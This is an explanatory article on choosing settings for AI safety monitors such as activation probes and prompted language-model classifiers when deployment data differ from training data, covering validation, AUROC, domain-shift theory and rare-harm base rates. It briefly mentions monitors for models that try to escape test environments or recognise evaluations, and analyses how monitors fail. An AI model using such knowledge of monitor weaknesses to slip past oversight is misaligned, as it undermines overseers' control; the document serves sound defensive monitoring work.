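# Choosing the Settings of AI Safety Monitors Automatically When Deployment Differs from Training

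## Safety monitors and the settings that have to be chosen

A safety monitor is a detector that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags what may be harmful or wrong. Companies that run large language models use monitors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. They also use them to watch the models' own behavior. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that identifies, in real time, a model's attempts to aggressively probe or escape its testing environment.

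Every monitor has settings that somebody must choose before it runs. The usual method is to train many versions with different settings on labelled examples, score each version on other labelled examples and keep the one that scores best. A computer can do all of this automatically, but the result is reliable only to the extent that the labelled examples resemble the data the monitor will process in use. Work on what to do when they differ comes from three fields: domain adaptation (the study of models that must work on data unlike their training data), hyperparameter optimisation and runtime monitoring.

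### Kinds of monitor

Activation probes are the kind of monitor that needs the least computation. A language model splits text into units called tokens and, at each of its layers, computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, and reported that the probes needed about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

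The monitors that take more compute to run come in two forms. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on a classification task. A prompted language model needs no such training. The operator writes a question, attaches the conversation and reads the answer. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, ask the model for a 1 or a 0. The score is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of both answers. The wording of the prompt is also a setting. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four prompt templates and kept the one that scored best on development data for each model. The wording could make a great difference, especially for the smaller models.

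A cascade combines a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more. The first monitor scores everything and passes only the doubtful cases to the second. McKenzie and colleagues send a language model a chosen percentage of conversations, those with probe scores nearest the median, and average the two scores. A common alternative uses two thresholds. It dismisses cases that score below the lower one, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and refers the rest to the second monitor. Either kind of cascade has all the settings of its two monitors and at least one more.

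An older family of runtime monitors rejects an image classifier's predictions when they are probably wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of scoring how doubtful a prediction is. Two use the classifier's outputs: the highest probability it gives to any class, and an "energy" that combines the raw outputs for all classes. The other two use its internal features, either measuring their distance from the centre of the nearest class or checking whether they fall inside boxes drawn around the training data. These monitors guard against error more than against malice, and results on them apply to language-model monitors only by inference.

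### From text to alarm

Suppose a user writes that negligence at a building site is putting everyone in danger. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on high-stakes examples that included a very similar message. They monitored Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. At each layer, the model represents the message as a sequence of activation vectors $\boldsymbol a_1, \dots, \boldsymbol a_S$, one per token.

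The designer of a monitor must choose which *layer* of the model it reads. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by five-fold cross-validation. They split the labelled data into five parts, trained on four and scored on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been used for scoring, and averaged the results. Layer 30 did better in a later run of the same procedure, but they kept layer 31. A monitor can also read more than one layer. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences against attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompting, read all layers by default.

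A linear probe with weights $\theta$ gives token $s$ the score $\theta^\top \boldsymbol a_s$, and a message needs one score, not one per token. The rule that combines them is the *token pooling*. The simplest rules are the mean and the maximum,

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \theta^\top \boldsymbol a_s, \qquad f_{\text{max}} = \max_{s}\, \theta^\top \boldsymbol a_s .$$

Taking the mean of the token scores dilutes one dangerous sentence in a long message, whereas taking the maximum lets one alarming word determine the result. Other rules use only the last token, take the highest average over any short window, or weight tokens by their own scores (softmax pooling) or by a second learned vector (attention pooling). Attention, softmax and mean did best in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, and the last token did consistently badly. Some rules have their own settings, such as the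 window length, which was 40 tokens for McKenzie and colleagues and 16 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The window length matters only if the rule that uses it is chosen, which makes it a conditional hyperparameter. Some probes skip pooling and read a single position. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes that position in its search, although its probes predict whether a model will solve a problem and are not safety monitors.

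*Architecture* means the form of the function that maps activations to a score. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of truthfulness probes, compares three linear forms: logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, and a difference of means, whose weights are the average activation of one class minus that of the other. Small neural networks are another option.

Three more settings control training. *Regularisation* penalises large weights, usually by adding $\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The hyperparameter is $\alpha$, the strength of the penalty. The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. McKenzie and colleagues started at 0.005 and reduced it during training, and Martin and Roger, whose monitors are whole language models, found it important to tune. The *random seed*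 determines the initial weights, and with some architectures two seeds give noticeably different probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss.

The last setting is the *threshold* $\tau$. A logistic function $\sigma$ maps the pooled score to a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when $\sigma(f_\theta) > \tau$.

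In this chain, the training algorithm sets only the learned weights, which are $\theta$ and, in most designs, a constant offset. Every other setting is a hyperparameter, meaning it is fixed outside the training of the weights. A candidate is one monitor trained with one combination of hyperparameters. An operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining, unlike the other hyperparameters. The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of options for each of the others. Eighty layers, six pooling rules and three regularisation strengths make 1,440 candidates, and a hundred seeds for each would make 144,000.

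### Automated selection as a two-level problem

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write the search for hyperparameters as one optimisation wrapped around another:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \mathcal M(h_\lambda, \mathcal V) \qquad \text{such that} \qquad h_\lambda = A(\mathcal D, \lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a combination of hyperparameters and $\Lambda$ the set of combinations under consideration. The learning algorithm $A$ takes the training data $\mathcal D$ and returns the candidate $h_\lambda$; this is the inner problem, and for a probe it means finding the weights that minimise the training loss plus the penalty. The outer problem compares the finished candidates by a score $\mathcal M$ on separate validation data $\mathcal V$. (With a score such as accuracy, where higher is better, one maximises.)

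The two levels cannot be merged by minimising the training loss over weights and hyperparameters together. The penalty $\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ can only add to the loss, so the joint minimum is always at the smallest permitted $\alpha$, whatever the data, and the weights are regularised as little as the permitted range allows. A hyperparameter of this kind is useful only for improving performance on data outside the training set, so a good setting can be found only by using such data.

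The outer search has three standard methods. One is *grid search*, which tries every combination of a few listed values for each hyperparameter. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) used it to choose the layer, the pooling rule (from four options) and the regularisation constant (from three values) for probes that look for insecure code. The selected constant was 0.01 for all five models. This was the lowest value tried, so an even lower one might have worked better.

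*Random search* draws combinations from a fixed distribution. It tends to do better than a grid when only a few of the hyperparameters matter. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a three-by-three grid tests three values of it, while nine random draws test nine. The number of draws needed still grows with the number of hyperparameters that matter. If three hyperparameters each have to land in the right half of their range, a random draw succeeds one time in eight, and Franceschi and colleagues calculate that it takes 23 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

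*Bayesian optimisation* uses the results of earlier trials to guide the search. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method fits a statistical model, called the surrogate, which takes little compute and predicts the score of an untried combination, with an estimate of uncertainty. An acquisition function then selects the next combination to train, balancing promising predictions against the need to explore untested regions.

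All of these methods repeatedly propose a combination and obtain its score, but they don't define how the score is calculated. In the formula, it is calculated using $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal V$, and Franceschi and colleagues assume that $\mathcal V$ is an independent sample from the same distribution as the training data. If the score ranks candidates wrongly for where the monitor will be deployed, a better search method will still select the wrong candidate.

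### Error rates, and what AUROC leaves out

A monitor can err in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Write $s(x)$ for the score of a case $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = P\big(s(x) > \tau \mid \text{harmless}\big), \qquad \mathrm{FNR}(\tau) = P\big(s(x) \le \tau \mid \text{harmful}\big).$$

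Raising $\tau$ lowers the first and raises the second, or at best leaves them where they were. To compare candidates without settling on a threshold, researchers usually turn to the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate as $\tau$ runs through all its values. It equals the probability that a random harmful case $x^+$ scores above a random harmless one $x^-$ (a tie counts as half):

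$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot set a threshold. If three harmless cases score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and three harmful ones score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 misses one of the three harmful cases. If every score is halved, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 1, but the same threshold misses all three. As Dang and colleagues point out for image monitors, a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but doesn't guarantee that it is easy to find. There are separate methods for finding one.

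AUROC also averages over false positive rates that no operator would accept. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the false positive rate held at 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. The probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller language model than the one the probes were applied to, on AUROC but lost to it at a 1% false positive rate. The selection criterion, the score used to rank candidates, can therefore change which monitor wins even without any difference between training and deployment. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger partly address this with a variant of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This variant concentrates on the range that matters in deployment, but it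 also does not determine the threshold.

### Source, target and the ways they differ

The labelled data come from the source distribution, and the data in deployment come from the target distribution. Let $p_S(x, y)$ and $p_T(x, y)$ be the probabilities of an input $x$ with correct label $y$ under the source and the target. Domain shift, also called distribution shift, is any difference between these two distributions. Three forms of it affect a monitor differently.

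In a *covariate shift*, some inputs become more or less common but the correct label for each input stays the same: $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ while $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on short prompts, but the probes then had to handle prompts of up to about a million tokens. A request for a cyberattack keeps its label when several code repositories surround it. Some authors use the term more loosely. Dang and colleagues apply it to any input from outside the training distribution, such as a brightened, pixelated or blurred image.

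A *change in prevalence* alters how common harm is, $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$, but not what harmful and harmless cases look like, so $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, but a service whose users mostly want recipes and help with spreadsheets would see far fewer. When only prevalence changes, the false positive rate, false negative rate and AUROC stay the same. The share of alarms that are correct changes, and so does the threshold an operator should prefer.

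The third form is a *change in what counts as harmful*. The rule for labelling changes, so the same input now has a different correct label, and $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$. A company causes this overnight when it rewrites its usage policy. Martin and Roger deliberately created an extreme case. They fine-tuned a language model to classify conversations as harmful or not, then kept the same sort of conversations but asked whether the user was French. The model kept answering yes to the harmful ones, although it would have answered correctly before the fine-tuning. More unlabelled conversations could not have exposed the fault, because only the question had changed.

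Real deployments can mix all three. McKenzie and colleagues trained on messages written by GPT-4o, and their test data included medical transcripts and people's conversations with chatbots, which differ from the training data in topic, length and style.

### Adapting a monitor and selecting one

The two broad responses to a shift are to *adapt* the monitor or to *select* one from a set of candidates. Adapting means changing the monitor's learned weights to suit the target. McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic messages and trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on labelled examples from the datasets on which they would test it. As few as 32 examples improved it. Selecting means leaving every candidate's weights unchanged and choosing the one expected to do best on the target. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) did this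 with probes for whether a model's activations distinguish a test from real use. It had 480 probes, from six training sets and 80 layers, and used AUROC on a single dataset to choose the best layer for each training set.

Adapting a monitor adds hyperparameters, such as how many examples to use, how long to train on them and at what learning rate, so somebody still has to choose among the resulting monitors by a score. Adaptation and selection are easy to confuse because much of the research on selection under shift developed within domain adaptation, where the candidates are themselves adapted models.

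## Why a validation score can pick the wrong monitor after a shift

Anyone who deploys the candidate with the best validation score is relying on a short argument:

1. A candidate's validation score estimates its error on the source.
2. A candidate with a lower source error than another also has a lower target error.
3. Therefore the candidate with the best validation score is the best one to deploy.

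Candidate $h$ has error rate $e_S(h)$ on the source and $e_T(h)$ on the target. Premise 1 follows from ordinary statistics, since with $n$ independent validation examples, the estimate of $e_S(h)$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{e_S(h)\,(1-e_S(h))/n}$, or about 0.2 percentage points for a 4% error and 10,000 examples. A shift doesn't affect this estimate, because the source has not changed.

The argument fails at premise 2. The premise is trivially true without a shift, since $e_S(h) = e_T(h)$ for every candidate. After a shift, whether it holds depends on how these candidates respond to that specific change, which more source data cannot test.

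Premise 2 requires only that the candidates' ranking by error rate stay the same, so the error rates themselves can change. Suppose three candidates have source errors of 2%, 3% and 5% and target errors of 20%, 30% and 50%. Every estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but the operator still picks the best candidate, even though its error is 20% rather than the expected 2%. Conversely, if two candidates have source errors of 3.0% and 3.1% and target errors of 3.2% and 3.0%, the estimates are nearly exact, but the operator picks the worse candidate, whose target error is only 0.2 percentage points higher.

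Selection regret measures that cost. It is the target error of the chosen candidate $\hat h$ minus the target error of the best candidate in the set $H$:

$$\text{regret} = e_T(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} e_T(h).$$

Oracle selection picks the monitor that performs best on labelled target data, so its regret is zero by definition. A monitor with low regret can still miss most of the harm if all the candidates are poor.

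### Two probes and a change in prompt length

Suppose an operator has two probes. Probe A is very accurate on short prompts but poor on long ones. Probe B is slightly less accurate than A on short prompts and much more accurate on long ones.

| | Error on short prompts | Error on long prompts | Overall error, 95% short | Overall error, 50% short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 21% |
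| Probe B | 4% | 8% | 4.2% | 6% |

If 95% of the validation prompts are short, probe A's error rate is 0.3 points lower than probe B's, so probe A is selected. If half of the deployment prompts are long, probe A errs on 21% of all deployment prompts and probe B on 6%, so choosing probe A has a regret of 15 points. This is a pure covariate shift because the mix of prompts changed, but the correct labels and each probe's error rates on short and long prompts did not.

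The ranking reverses after a smaller shift than the table suggests. If $r$ is the share of long prompts, probe A's error is $2 + 38r$ percent and probe B's is $4 + 4r$ percent. These are equal when $r = 1/17$, or about 5.9%. The source has 5% long prompts, so one more long prompt in every hundred makes probe A the wrong choice.

A careful operator could have caught this by checking the long prompts separately. About 50 of 1,000 validation prompts would be long, and probe A would get about 20 of them wrong, against 4 for probe B. This difference had little effect on the overall average because long prompts made up only 5% of it. Weighting them by their share of deployment prompts, as in importance weighting, would have reversed the choice.

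One common reason a candidate does well on the source and badly elsewhere is that it relies on a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the label in the source but otherwise unrelated to it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a classifier that recognises cars by the highway behind them. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The classifier can score highly on held-out source images, because the highway is there too, and arbitrarily badly on images where highways no longer go with cars. Choosing by validation score on source data therefore favours classifiers that use the cue as much as training does.

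### When the source does not cover the target

Now suppose the source contains no long prompts. Take two candidates, $f$ and $g$, that give the same verdict on every short prompt and opposite verdicts on every long one. Imagine two possible deployments with the same prompts, of which a share $u$ are long. In one, $f$ is right about every long prompt, and in the other $g$ is.

A selection rule that uses no target labels has the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled prompts in both cases, so it selects $f$ with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected regret is $(1-p)\,u$ where $f$ is right and $p\,u$ where $g$ is right. The two add up to $u$, so at least one of them is $u/2$ or more. If half of the prompts are long, a rule that always makes the same choice has a regret of 50 points in one of the two deployments, and a coin flip has an expected regret of 25 points in both.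 No rule has a lower worst-case expected regret than the coin flip, however many unlabelled prompts it uses.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved general results of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their theorems cover any algorithm that takes labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and returns a classifier. The algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, the classifier's target error is within a small margin of the lowest in a given class of classifiers. If that class is the set of candidate monitors, success means low selection regret, so the theorems apply to selecting monitors as well as to training them.

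They examine three assumptions that people often make to justify using a classifier on new data:

- The unlabelled inputs of source and target look alike.
- Some classifier in the class has a low error on both.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so the same input always has the same correct label.

Covariate shift together with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough, and one example shows how little it may guarantee. The inputs are evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The source has every odd-numbered point, all labeled 0, and the target has every even-numbered point, all labeled 1. The classifiers are simple thresholds that label everything below a cut-off 1 and everything above it 0. No point belongs to both distributions, so the covariate-shift assumption holds. The points also alternate so finely that the two sets of inputs look almost identical when compared by how many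 fall in each interval. Yet the threshold with zero error on the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

The two assumptions that do suffice together are that the inputs look alike and that one classifier does well on both distributions. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the standard bound, which holds for every candidate $h$:

$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + A + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\big[e_S(h') + e_T(h')\big].$$

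Here $A$ is the largest difference between source and target in how often any two candidates disagree. An operator can estimate it from unlabelled data. The same reasoning works with source and target exchanged, so no candidate's source and target errors differ by more than $A + \lambda$. The candidate with the lowest source error therefore has a regret of at most $2(A + \lambda)$. For the two probes, $\lambda$ is the sum of probe B's errors, 4.2 + 6 = 10.2 points, so the bound is at least 20.4 points, while the actual regret was 15.

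The difficulty in practice is that nobody can measure $\lambda$ without target labels. Training a model so that its internal features look the same on source and target does not help by itself. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that matching features and a small source error do not guarantee a low target error.

Another approach is to assume covariate shift and require every input that occurs in the target to have some probability in the source. Let $C$ be the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability over all inputs that occur in the target. If $C$ is above zero, then $e_T(h) \le e_S(h)/C$. The bound is very useful when the source error is almost zero and much less useful otherwise. In the two-probe example, long prompts make up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, so $C = 0.1$ if long prompts are otherwise of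 the same kind in both. The bound then limits probe A's target error to 39% and probe B's to 42%, which is correct but ranks the probes in the wrong order.

One can also assume that similar inputs nearly always have the same label, so that the boundary between harmful and harmless inputs runs through regions with few examples. Ben-David shows that under this assumption, together with covariate shift and coverage, copying the label of the nearest source example works, with an error term that shrinks as $m^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $m$ labelled examples in $d$ dimensions. Halving that term takes $2^{d+1}$ times as much data, or about 2,000 times as much in ten dimensions. Activation vectors typically have thousands of dimensions, so this guarantee is of no practical use for a probe unless the relevant differences lie in very few directions.

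Even under strong assumptions, adapting to a shift may require an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even if a small, known class contains a classifier that is perfect on the target distribution.

These worst-case results show that nothing in the source data or in unlabelled deployment data can rule out a misleading validation score, not that validation scores usually mislead. Labelled deployment data can rule it out, as can outside knowledge about how the shift works.

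### How a longer search adds optimism

Premise 1 also needs a qualification. It holds for a candidate that somebody picked before looking at the scores. The winner of a search is a different matter, because it probably had some luck. Write $\hat e_S(h)$ for the measured validation error. On average, the lowest measured error in a set is no higher than the lowest true error, and usually it is lower:

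$$\mathbb E\big[\min_{h} \hat e_S(h)\big] \le \min_{h} e_S(h).$$

Suppose every candidate has a true source error of 10% and the validation set has 500 examples. A single candidate's measured error will usually be within a percentage point or two of 10%. If the measured errors vary independently, the lowest of ten will be about 8%, and the lowest of 1,440 (the earlier grid of probe settings) about 6%. The real effect is smaller because the measured errors of candidates scored on the same examples tend to vary together.

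In this example, luck makes the winner look better than it is but causes no regret, since all the candidates are equally good. Rescoring the winner on fresh source data would correct the estimate. A long search is more dangerous under a shift, because each additional candidate is another chance to find a monitor that relies on a spurious cue. Its source error really is low, so fresh source data will not reveal that problem.

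Some evidence that validation scores are optimistic comes from a study of engineering models, not safety monitors. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tuned models that predict quantities such as the strength of concrete or the remaining life of an engine, with a 95% interval around each prediction. The default settings were always among the candidates, so the tuned model could never do worse than the default on the validation data. On test data from the same distribution, it did better than the default in only 59% of cases. Some of the other cases were ties because the search kept the default, but in others the validation gain must have been at least partly luck.

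They also found that a careless split of the data can make the problem worse. In their turbofan engine data, they set the width of the intervals using either whole engines kept out of training or single readings from engines that were also in training. The second method gave intervals that were 10–30% narrower and covered 2–6 percentage points fewer of the true values on new engines. Synthetic conversations written from one template could plausibly cause the same problem for a probe if some ended up in the training set and others in the validation set. That is an inference, but keeping everything from one template on the same side of the split is an easy check.

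### When the ranking survives

If premise 2 failed often and badly, machine learning would work much worse than it does. The best-known evidence for the premise comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and measured each model's accuracy on a source test set and a shifted one. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, and in many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance. For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world, it accounted for 98.4%.

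When Miller and colleagues varied the hyperparameters (model size, regularisation and the optimisation algorithm), the models stayed on the same line relating source accuracy to target accuracy ($R^2 = 0.99$). The line was not the diagonal, so source accuracy differed from target accuracy, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. Tuning those classifiers on source data would therefore have selected good settings for the target.

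Even a line this tight does not determine how the best candidates rank on the target. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, whereas the best few candidates in a search are usually close together. With $R^2 = 0.99$ and normally distributed scatter, a candidate that leads another by a tenth of a standard deviation on the source is better on the target only about three times in four. However, these mistakes reduce target performance only slightly, because the scatter that causes them is small.

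Target accuracy varied widely in some tests, including one on Camelyon17, a dataset from the WILDS collection of real-world shifts. The task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the target images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source, target accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Choosing among these models by source accuracy is no better than picking at random, and the regret could reach 45 points. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The shift sounds mild, since it comes largely from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. A description of the two shifts would not have been enough to predict that the models would keep their ranking on new satellite images but not on images from a new hospital.

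*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission or loan repayment, and 19 types of model. This extends the evidence for premise 2 beyond images, but only weakly, because the figure pools all the tasks, while someone choosing a monitor has one task and many candidates. Some tasks are easier than others on both source and target, and that alone would produce a high correlation even if source accuracy were useless for ranking the models within each task. The points furthest from the trend came from the four tasks in which the share of each label changed most.

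### Graded shifts in engineering data

Lawal and colleagues tested whether gains from tuning carry over as a shift gets worse. They used seven datasets and compared no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. In the soft shift, the target contained more cases from one end of a range, such as older concrete, but still overlapped with the source. In the hard shift, five datasets had targets entirely outside the source's range, and in the other two the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, for example because engines developed a new kind of fault.

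They tuned on source data only, trying eight combinations of settings for most methods. They then compared how much tuning improved on the default settings on validation data and on test data. They measured improvement as a reduction in the Winkler score, which is the width of an interval plus a penalty when the true value falls outside it.

| Shift | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Tuned model beats default |
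|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard | 0.04 | 49% |

A soft shift did not visibly reduce the benefit of tuning. Under a hard shift, tuning on source data was no more likely to improve the score than to worsen it, and the change was sometimes very large. For one method, the setting chosen on source data made the score 419% worse on ship-turbine data and 60% better on data about heating buildings.

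In the heating example, the models were trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25% and then had to predict the heating load at 40%. The observed average was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the same as at 25% glazing, because a decision tree returns a constant beyond the last value in its training data. An ensemble of neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The operator could not have determined from the source data which behaviour would suit the new buildings. This is a practical case of the impossibility argument, which would apply equally to probes that agree on every validation prompt but differ on longer ones.

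These correlations are limited evidence because they pool eight tuned methods, seven datasets and five repetitions, and compare each tuned model only with its default. They therefore do not describe the full ranking within any one search. The datasets are also small, with at most 3,000 training rows. Still, the correlation is much higher for targets that the source covers (0.40) than for targets that it mostly does not cover (0.04), as the theory predicts.

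### A safety classifier at PAN 2026

A result much closer to AI monitoring comes from PAN, a series of public competitions in text analysis. In one 2026 task, entrants had to classify an AI system's written reasoning as safe or unsafe, given the reasoning and the user's query. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry whose test data differed sharply from its training data. The training texts averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps and were in a single language, while the test texts averaged five steps and were in more than 15 languages.

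Condrey had macro F1 scores on validation data for four classifiers. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each class, then averages the scores of the two classes.

| Classifier | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
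| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

The classifier with the best validation score scored 0.386 lower on the test, but it still came second of the four, only 0.052 behind the best. Scores fell sharply, but much of the ranking stayed the same, with a rank correlation of +0.6 between validation and test. The table therefore contradicts Condrey's description of the relation as inverse and the claim that the validation winner did worst of all. Four classifiers on one task are far too few to establish a general pattern in either direction.

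Condrey attributes the collapse to validation favouring features that stop occurring after the shift. The clearest measurements come from a companion task, telling human solutions from AI ones. One feature in that task detected a "Final Answer" label that a particular AI model tends to write. The label occurred in 93.6% of the training examples and in none of the test examples. Even among features that kept occurring, a set of vocabulary measures raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009. XLM-RoBERTa plausibly relied on similar cues in the safety task, but Condrey did not measure this.

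The shortfall is larger when the comparison includes systems that had no validation score. Condrey also tried asking two simpler questions: whether the query was harmful, and whether the response contained a refusal in any of 22 languages. A text counted as unsafe if the query was harmful and no refusal appeared. This method scored 0.640 on the test, and combining it with further language-model judgments raised the score to 0.660. The classifier with the best validation score scored 0.212 lower than the combined system, about four times its shortfall against the best of the original four.

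## What rare harms, adapting attackers and model updates add

Most methods for selecting a model under distribution shift come from work on image classifiers and similar systems. The test sets for those systems contain plenty of examples of every class, the images don't change in response to the classifier, and one error usually counts as much as another. Few of these conditions hold for a safety monitor. An activation probe has a further problem because its inputs come from another model, whose developer keeps changing it.

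### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Among a million requests, the monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful ones but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

The share of alarms that are correct is the precision. If $\pi$ is the prevalence of harm,

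$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000 for half of the alarms to be correct. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same point about detecting computer intrusions. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000.

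Tests of monitors usually hide how many false alerts there are for each true one when harm is rare, because harm is far too common in the test data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in the records of AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks occurred in 1 in 100,000 sessions, the same error rates would give about 25,000 false alerts for every true one.

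The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. If 1 exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 10 of those 500 flags could be correct.

### Estimating what a monitor misses

Rarity also makes the false negative rate much harder to estimate. If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, an operator who labels requests at random needs about 10 million labels to find 100 harmful ones. Even then, an estimated false negative rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a monitor that misses 10% of harmful requests from one that misses 12%. With the same labels, an estimated false positive rate of 0.1% would have a standard error of about 0.001 percentage points.

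About nine in ten random samples of 10,000 requests contain no harmful cases. Standard selection assumes that the validation set has enough examples of each class to score every candidate setting, but random samples of real traffic have too few harmful ones. Operators can collect or write harmful examples instead, but the estimate then applies to those examples, which may differ from the attacks that real users attempt.

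Labelling only the requests that the current monitor flags takes much less work, but it gives biased estimates. Suppose monitor A is in use and catches 90 of 100 harmful requests. Candidate B would catch 95: 85 of those that A catches and all 10 that A misses. Reviewers who label only A's alarms see 90 harmful requests. A caught all of them and B would have caught 85, so A appears to miss nothing and B appears to miss 5.6%. In fact, A misses 10% and B would miss 5%. Labelling more of A's alarms would not correct the ranking.

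The comparison of false alarms is biased in B's favour, because reviewers see every false alarm that A raises but only those of B's that A also raised. Ordinary validation assumes that whether a case gets a label does not depend on how the candidates score it. Labelling a random share of the unflagged requests would restore that condition, and some sampling schemes need fewer labels than purely random sampling.

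### Unequal costs

Accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, and AUROC assigns no cost to either. An operator with costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{alarm}}$ would want to minimise

$$\pi\, c_{\text{miss}}\,\mathrm{FNR} + (1-\pi)\, c_{\text{alarm}}\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Suppose one monitor misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, while a stricter one misses 30% and flags 0.01%. On a test set that is half harmful, their error rates are about 5% and 15%, so the first monitor is clearly better. In a million requests with 10 harmful ones, the first monitor misses 1 and raises 1,000 false alarms, while the stricter one misses 3 and raises 100. The stricter monitor is then the better choice unless a miss is more than 450 times as bad as a false alarm.

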